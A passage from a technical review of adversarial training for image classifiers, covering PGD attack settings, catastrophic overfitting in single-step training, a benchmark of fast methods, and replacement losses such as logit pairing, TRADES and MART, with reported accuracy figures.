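Increasing the number of attack steps from four to ten added about three points in both settings, but increasing it from ten to sixteen added only about half a point, and repeated ten-step runs varied by about a quarter of a point. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, so there is little reason to use more than ten steps.

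Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, also found little or no benefit from raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a step size of ε/6. They reason that the attack needs enough steps to cross the allowed range, and that extra steps add little. Twelve steps of ε/6 can cross the range, which runs from −ε to ε, from any starting point. At a budget of 8/255, the range is 16/255 wide; the seven steps of Mądry and colleagues cover 14/255, and the usual ten cover 20/255.

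*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, for classifiers of cybersecurity data, PGD can be weaker than the single-step attack FGSM if its steps are too small. Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, so PGD cannot use all of a larger budget, whereas FGSM uses it all in one step. PGD became stronger as the step size increased and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. Steps can also be too large. With 20 steps, Wang and colleagues got the most robust networks at step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4, and less robust ones at ε and ε/8. Step size matters even more in single-step training. In *SORA* (2026), removing the rule that adapts the step size cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23% on a set of medical images.

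Restarts make an attack stronger in testing, but training usually omits them. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per batch, because PGD already draws a new random start each time the same image comes up.

### The attacker's loss and target

The attack usually maximizes the cross-entropy, the same loss that the weight update lowers. Gowal and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the prediction on the attacked image differs from the prediction on the original. Maximizing this divergence gave higher clean accuracy (88.21%, against 84.85% for cross-entropy) but lower robust accuracy (48.53%, against 50.80%).

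The other is a margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The network trained this way looked the most robust of the three under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss, with 54.72% accuracy, but dropped to 48.79% under the stronger mix of attacks. With the extra images, it dropped from 61.53% to 55.18%. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. The result weakens Robey and colleagues' case for attacking score differences, though their method ran a separate search for each wrong class and did about as well as cross-entropy.

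An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted one aims for a specific class. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack using five restarts with targeted runs toward nine classes. The targeted attack lowered accuracy more on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the untargeted one was usually stronger on MNIST. Accuracy under the two attacks differed by 1.75 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and by more than 12 points for one other defense. Training normally uses a single untargeted search to save computation.

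### Batch normalization and the budget

Batch-normalization layers use the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode and stored running averages in evaluation mode. If the layers stay in training mode during the attack, every intermediate PGD step also updates the stored averages, which the finished model uses on real inputs. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two modes on six architectures. Using evaluation mode during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction, so the paper recommended it.

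The training budget can differ from the test budget. When Gowal and colleagues trained at 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 83.60%. With the extra images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.36 points.

Pang and colleagues found that growing the budget from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data made almost no difference. AutoAttack accuracy was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% for a fixed budget. In 2019, Balaji and colleagues proposed setting a separate budget for each image, which also trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues considered the question of when to use larger or adaptive budgets largely unexplored.

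### Measuring convergence

A high loss does not show whether the attack has finished its search, because the highest possible loss differs from image to image. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of convergence, the first-order stationary condition:

c = ε·‖g‖₁ − δ·g.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The measure c is the most the loss could still rise within the budget if the gradient did not change. In the two-pixel example, c starts at 0.80 and is 0.64, 0.26 and 0 after the three steps. It reaches zero even though (8, 8) has a higher loss, so a value of zero can indicate a local maximum that is not the worst case.

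On CIFAR-10, attacked images with lower values of c had higher losses and lower accuracy. The measure also separated good step sizes from bad ones when their loss distributions were almost identical. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise found that average loss was a poor guide. Two models adversarially trained with different budgets had similar average loss curves under a 20-step attack. But the attack succeeded at widely scattered steps on the model with the smaller training budget, and on the other model it still had not succeeded on many inputs after all 20 steps.

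Wang and colleagues also proved that training approaches a stationary point, with a remaining error proportional to the largest allowed value of c. However, the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the budget, which would give each image a single maximum, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found many separate maxima.

### Weaker attacks early in training

Wang and colleagues measured c during training and came to suspect that strong attacks are unnecessary at first and may even do harm. When they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data and PGD afterward, the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout. They then developed a schedule called dynamic training, in which PGD stops perturbing an image once c falls below a threshold. The threshold declines from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 passes.

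A wide network trained with dynamic training had 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under a 30-step attack on score differences, the gain shrank to half a point (47.27% against 46.8%), and its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. An earlier curriculum by Cai and colleagues, which gradually increases the number of PGD steps, did slightly better than standard adversarial training under PGD but 4.5 points worse under the attack on score differences. Wang and colleagues note that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of attack strength because extra steps can overshoot.

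### "Friendly" adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, weakened the attack throughout training. Their method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or a set number of steps later. If the attack never succeeds, it runs to the end. Most attacks stop quickly early in training and take more steps as the model improves, so the method also works as a curriculum. Stopping early saves computation.

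They argued that full-strength PGD pushes images of one class deep into the region of another, where the network cannot fit both classes. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of an internal layer. The classes overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD, but much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. A misclassified image counts as one error however confident the mistake is, so in their view an example just past the boundary is enough to correct the model. They concluded that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on clean images.

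A test by Pang and colleagues does not support that conclusion. On a ResNet-18, three versions of early stopping raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to between 85.67% and 86.56%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than a percentage point, which suggested little loss of robustness, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.6%. Gowal and colleagues found that training with only two or four PGD steps similarly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

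Pang and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, mattered more than any of the attack settings they tested. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 on a wide network increased AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%. Published methods had used both values, and Wang and colleagues used the lower one. A gain of one or two points over another paper's figures is therefore weak evidence that a new training attack is better, unless both networks were trained with the same settings.

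## Single-step training, its sudden failures and the cost of computation

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. A forward pass computes the network's output for a batch of images, and a backward pass computes gradients. A full backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step is equivalent to about three. An attack step needs one forward pass and a gradient for the image alone, which together are equivalent to about two forward passes. Ten attack steps are therefore equivalent to about 20 forward passes, and the weight update adds three, for a total of about 23, or 7.7 times the computation of an ordinary training step.

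Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of nine times is higher because they used the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. Their code runs one forward pass on the clean images before the attack and two more to compute the loss. The final backward pass covers both versions and takes as much computation as four forward passes. With the 20 for the attack, the total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the three for an ordinary training step.

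Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used a rougher rule, in which each attack step takes as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with a ten-step attack would then take 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. They measured 5,418 minutes for training with a seven-step attack and 780 for ordinary training. That ratio of 6.9 lies between the 5.7 given by the detailed count and the 8 given by their rule.

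### Ways to make the attack cheaper

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, instead of running separate attack steps. The pass that computes gradients for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Since one pass gives only one attack step, the method trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m. Each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one.

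With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. The network trained with seven-step PGD had 45.53% accuracy under the same attack. A smaller m preserves more clean accuracy but gives less robustness. The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet possible in about two days on one workstation with four graphics processors, whereas earlier groups had used 53 and 128 processors.

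Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the perturbation left over from the previous batch helped only because it was not zero. They tested FGSM training with different starting points at a budget of 8/255. Starting from zero gave 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, starting from the leftover perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from a random point within the budget gave 44.01%. With the random start, lengthening the step to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0%.

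"Fast is better than free" concluded that FGSM with a random start was as effective as PGD, although its own seven-step PGD network reached a higher robust accuracy, 50.69%, with the same training schedule. Much of the speed came from that schedule, which used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once. With these changes, FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while seven-step PGD and free training both took about 17.5 minutes. Free training lost its advantage over PGD because it needed 80 epochs (passes through the data) and PGD needed ten.

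de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treated the random start as a change to the training image instead of a part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore move by as much as 24/255. Clipping would cancel part of the gradient step and leave a perturbation closer to pure noise, and in their tests it considerably reduced robustness.

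*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) introduced GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the loss. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. GradAlign therefore penalizes the network when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction, as measured by their cosine. This makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation.

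Other methods, such as ATTA and FGSM-PGI, store each image's perturbation from earlier epochs and use it as the next starting point. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that starting points specific to each image can give more robust networks than random ones, but that storing them takes more memory.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the failure behind their 0% results. A network trained on single-step attacks loses nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch, but still resists the single-step attack used in training. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23 while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have missed the failure.

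The trainer can detect the collapse by attacking a few training images with PGD, and can then keep the weights from just before it. This is a poor remedy if the collapse comes early. The network that Wong and colleagues saved this way had 38.86% robust accuracy and only 71.14% clean accuracy.

Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, which destroys robustness on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting even over 200 epochs, but training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on test images.

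With a random start, training still collapses, but at a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed at large enough budgets.

A collapsed network may resist only attacks with certain step sizes. *SORA* describes a network trained at 8/255 whose accuracy under FGSM stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting and varies the step size during training to prevent it. It also proposes a warning signal that requires almost no extra computation, the agreement between the image gradient computed for the attack and the one available during the weight update. In one run, this agreement began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged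 from accuracy under PGD.

### The weight-drift study

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the collapse at a finer scale by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving the weights, together with their running average, every 100 batches. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% without warning. Between two of the 100-batch checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

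Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. After the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value along this line, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that training does almost nothing to prevent movement in this direction, so the weights drift, and that averaging many past weights smooths out the drift.

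The 7.5% figure may understate the change. Pan's training used label smoothing, which sets the target confidence in the correct class at about 60% instead of 100%. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then roughly 1.5, and an even guess across the classes gives 2.3. If Pan's measurement included the smoothing, a 7.5% change would be about a sixth of the range between those values.

The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. This does not work for plain FGSM, the method whose collapse Pan recorded, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. With resets, plain FGSM reached only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as choosing the best averaged checkpoint.

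The resets do work with a training method that Pan designed for them, which also penalizes differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with resets succeeded, averaging 50.45%. But the resets activated in only one of those four, and Pan notes that just adding measurements to the code can change which runs collapse.

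The evidence from that one run is fairly strong. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any monitoring, also saved it, and its final accuracy was 49.99%. Raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94% accuracy. Still, Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Averaged weights are also less dependable on harder data. In published logs of other fast methods, they did not fail in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, and in the other four they failed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. On CIFAR-100, they failed in all nine collapsed runs with usable logs, after a delay of 1 to 29 epochs.

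### Rival explanations

Pan's account does not explain why the weights move in a harmful direction. Random drift across a flat region should have no preferred direction, yet Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias. Other explanations concern what the network learns.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. In their run, the cosine between gradients at nearby points fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so a single gradient no longer indicated where the loss was high. They reproduced the collapse in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

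Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argued that a random start helps only by making perturbations shorter on average, which keeps them where the linear approximation is accurate. N-FGSM is evidence against this claim, because it avoids the collapse with longer perturbations. But it also keeps the loss surface smooth, as GradAlign does, which is consistent with their broader explanation. GradAlign may not always prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported success up to a budget of 32/255, but in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded collapses in all three of their GradAlign runs at 16/255.

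Another explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. The attack uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Zhao and colleagues summarize an argument by He and colleagues that the network learns to extract this information through a separate pathway. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones.

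Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to give a chosen output when it sees a particular pattern. They propose that FGSM perturbations in a collapsed network contain a weak pattern shared by all images of a class. When they penalized such patterns at a budget of 16/255, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 33.99%. Collapsed networks also had some unusually large weights, and penalizing these prevented the collapse in all three runs.

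Their other measurements fit the backdoor account less well. Perturbations for different classes overlapped completely in the collapsed network but were distinct in the healthy one, the reverse of what a strong class-wide trigger would produce. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. The success of their penalties does not prove the backdoor account either, since a penalty could stabilize training for some other reason.

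One of Pan's results suggests the damage extends beyond a few parts of the network. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised robust accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Unusually large weights scattered across many layers could still be responsible.

The explanations may be compatible, because a network that reads labels from perturbations would probably also have a sharply curved loss around each image. Several experiments could help separate them:

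- **Moving perturbations between images.** A researcher could take a collapsed network's perturbation for a cat and add it to a picture of a truck. A class-wide trigger should push the prediction toward "cat", while a shortcut specific to each image, or curvature alone, should not.
- **Timing.** Measuring trigger strength, gradient alignment and large weights at the same closely spaced checkpoints would show which changes first.
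- **Repeated restarts.** Training could restart many times from one checkpoint shortly before the collapse, with the batches in a different order each time. Random drift should take the weights in different directions, whereas a shortcut should pull them in a similar one.

### Fast methods under equal conditions

Published comparisons of fast methods often mix different networks, schedules and training data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, April 2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same network, 100 epochs of training and no extra data. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. LIET is a single-step method that removes label information during training.

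| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| PGD without averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
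| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 | 1.39 |

LIET came within half a point of the best PGD result in 37% of the time. Averaged PGD is the fair comparison because the fast methods in the table also use weight averaging, which counters gradual overfitting and raised PGD's result by about six points. The 37.28% for plain FGSM also comes from averaged weights at the best checkpoint, so it does not show how badly an unprotected run can end. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

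Some methods were unreliable. AutoAttack accuracy for FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across the three runs. NuAT, which penalizes inconsistent outputs, slightly outperformed LIET on CIFAR-10 with 50.10%, but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for averaged PGD.

Memory use and training time also changed with image size. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of memory, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD. LIET again matched averaged PGD, with 19.88% against 19.77%, in less than half the time.

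### Larger networks and datasets

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and small images, and the collapse may behave differently at larger scales. On full-size ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the opposite of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so this reversal could be chance.

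Storing perturbations is also less useful when the training set is large. The best CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images and used each only once or twice, so a stored perturbation would rarely be reused. Storing them all would take about 0.9 terabytes at one byte per pixel value. That model was trained with a ten-step attack, and the FastAT Benchmark excludes extra data, so neither shows whether single-step methods would do as well with this much data. The benchmark also gives every method the same number of epochs, so it does not test whether the time saved on the attack would increase robustness if used for a larger network or longer training.

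## Replacement losses, from logit pairing to TRADES

Other researchers kept the attack largely as it was and changed the loss that training minimizes. Training cannot directly minimize the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes a mistake, because this error has no useful gradient. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimizing it is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker.

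A surrogate loss should have a gradient, bound the error from above and be calibrated, so that minimizing it also minimizes the error. The usual choice, cross-entropy on the attacked input, does not measure how the network classifies the clean input. Most alternatives add a term that compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are its class scores before it converts them to probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training, proportional to the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. Ordinary adversarial training gives both versions the same label, but nothing in it indicates that the attacked image is more similar to its original than to other images of the class. The penalty was meant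 to supply that information.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. Their own PGD-trained network reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defense reached 1.5%. However, their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten steps can cover only 20/255 of an allowed range that is 32/255 wide, so from many starting points the attack could not reach the opposite edge.

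In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced the model's accuracy, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack made the model predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The test therefore did not directly refute the 27.9% figure, but no public model remained to support that figure.

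Pairing outputs can hide gradients because a network can lower the penalty without becoming robust. For example, dividing every logit by ten cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 and changes no prediction. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyzes logit pairing as a way to control the logits themselves. A network may also learn to match its outputs only at the points the training attack reaches. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that the paired network sometimes had a bumpier loss surface, with a lower loss close to the image. Gradient attacks needed more steps on this surface but still succeeded.

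Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined the method more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also examined two variants proposed by Kannan and colleagues that take less compute and use no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two random unaltered images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under a standard 40-step attack. Under an attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts, its accuracy fell to 5.0%. Accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%.

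Adversarial logit pairing held up better on MNIST, but its benefit there depended on how much of each training batch was attacked. It raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% when half the batch was attacked, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when the whole batch was. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to training on fully attacked batches raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that even the gains came from a distorted loss surface.

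### Deriving TRADES

Zhang and colleagues also compared clean and attacked outputs, but they derived their loss from a bound on the robust error. Suppose there are two classes, with label y equal to +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x). An attacker can cause an error on an input in two situations: the classifier already gets the input wrong, or it gets the input right but some allowed change moves it across the decision boundary. Therefore

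robust error = natural error + boundary error.

If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 clean images and an attacker can flip 35 of the others, the robust error is 50%.

A calibrated surrogate loss can handle the natural error. For the boundary error, if an allowed input x′ lies across the boundary from x, the scores f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is zero or negative. Let φ be a decreasing, nonnegative loss that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss. Then, for any positive λ, the boundary error is at most the average over inputs x of the largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over allowed x′. This term only measures whether the two predictions agree, so it doesn't use the label.

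With the hinge loss, the robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by at most the excess surrogate loss on clean inputs plus the boundary term. For other losses, the bound requires converting excess loss to excess error. The proof requires calibration only on clean inputs, so it doesn't depend on whether convex losses can be calibrated under attack, which is disputed.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is tight, meaning that some data distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it. They also checked it on a network that separates handwritten ones from threes, and described the remaining gap, 0.006 to 0.007, as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

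The method they built from this result, TRADES, goes beyond the proof. It extends the loss to many classes, drops the conversion step and solves the inner maximization only approximately. For each image it minimizes

−ln p(y) + β · max KL(p ‖ p′),

where p and p′ are the predicted probabilities on the clean and attacked images, and β stands for 1/λ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ p′) is the sum over classes of p·ln(p/p′), and it is zero when the predictions are identical. It therefore has no gradient at the unaltered image, and the attack has to start from a tiny random shift before following PGD steps that raise the divergence.

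Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked prediction, so its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. TRADES adds the loss on the clean prediction, −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to β times the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. With β = 6, the total is 0.105 + 1.358, or about 1.46.

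If the network instead gave the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both versions, the loss would be 0.51 under either method. With 0.7 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the TRADES loss would be 0.49, a third of its value in the first case, although the prediction on the attacked image is the same. A network can therefore lower the TRADES loss by becoming less confident on clean images.

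### The effect of β

Raising β gives more weight to agreement between the two predictions. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested them with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
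| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets steadily worse. Raising β from 1 to 2 adds 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, raising β across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. These results don't settle whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable.

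PGD can overestimate the robustness of models trained with low values of β, because TRADES can mask gradients too. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network with different random seeds. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack by at least eight points. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. One unstable run had 28.72% accuracy under PGD but 10.42% under AutoAttack, while a normal run had 24.41% and 20.27%. On CIFAR-10, one run out of six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at higher values.

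During unstable periods, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, much as in catastrophic overfitting, even though the attack took ten steps. The gradient of the divergence term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that comparing outputs with each other instead of with labels lets the network overfit to the training attack. To correct this, they monitor how well the attack converges and add random noise to ten batches when it converges poorly. This raised average AutoAttack accuracy for the affected seeds from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

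### MART and other ways to weight examples

TRADES applies the same β to every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They took the 13% of training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified without any attack, and an equal number that it classified correctly. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during retraining drastically reduced robustness, but doing the same to the correctly classified ones had only a slight effect. Using the weaker FGSM attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, whereas adding a divergence penalty for them improved robustness considerably.

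Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) multiplies the divergence by one minus the clean probability of the correct class, so an image with a clean probability of 0.9 gets a tenth of the full penalty and one with 0.3 gets seven tenths. MART also replaces the clean cross-entropy with the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus −ln(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class.

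Other researchers weighted images by how easily an attack succeeds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, by Yang, Kong and Kim, regularizes vulnerable images more heavily. GAIRAT, which *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes alongside MART, reweights the loss by each image's estimated distance from the decision boundary, using the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network as the estimate. Hitaj and others found in 2021 that multiplying the class scores by a constant made attacks on a GAIRAT network much more effective, a sign of gradient masking.

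*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) disputes MART's premise, arguing that aligning outputs on misclassified images is unnecessary or even harmful because the clean prediction is already wrong. Its method instead aligns the prediction on the attacked image with the prediction on an "inverse" adversarial example, an image altered to make the correct answer more likely.

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary farther from an image than the budget requires, which lowers clean accuracy. Helper-based training, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, pulls the boundary back by training on helper examples, which it makes by doubling each adversarial perturbation. It labels each helper with the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to the original adversarial example.

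### Squared errors and the quadratic upper bound

In 2022 Pang and others proposed replacing the divergence with the sum of squared differences between probabilities. In the example of a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, this squared distance is 0.18. It cannot exceed 2, whereas the divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme images have less influence. Cui and others showed that the divergence has the same gradients as a weighted squared error on score differences plus a cross-entropy with the other prediction as its target. A designer can then adjust each part separately.

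You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, returned to squared differences between logits. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature is at most 1/2. If z and z′ are the logits on the clean and attacked images, then

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The gradient ∇L(z) is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct label, so it needs no extra backward pass. The last term is the logit pairing penalty, with a coefficient that now comes from a proof. In the two-class example, if the two logits move by equal and opposite amounts, the bound is 0.105 + 0.179 + 0.401, or 0.69, compared with a true loss of 0.51. The inequality bounds the loss only for the perturbation the attack finds, so it gives no protection against a worse one that the attack missed.

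For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.33% to 49.91% with PGD training and from 45.17% to 47.00% with N-FGSM. With the less reliable FGSM with a random start, it lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%, which You and Lee attribute to poor adversarial examples. Compared with using the bound alone in PGD training, switching gradually from the bound to ordinary cross-entropy raised clean accuracy from 80.24% to 82.78% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 49.02%.

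### Gains under equal conditions

Wang and colleagues reported 55.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD for MART on a ResNet-18, compared with 50.25% for TRADES. They found none of the usual warning signs of gradient masking, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. Gowal and colleagues then compared the losses on one wide network with the same training setup and a stronger mix of attacks. The last two columns show results with 500,000 extra training images.

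| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain, budget of 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

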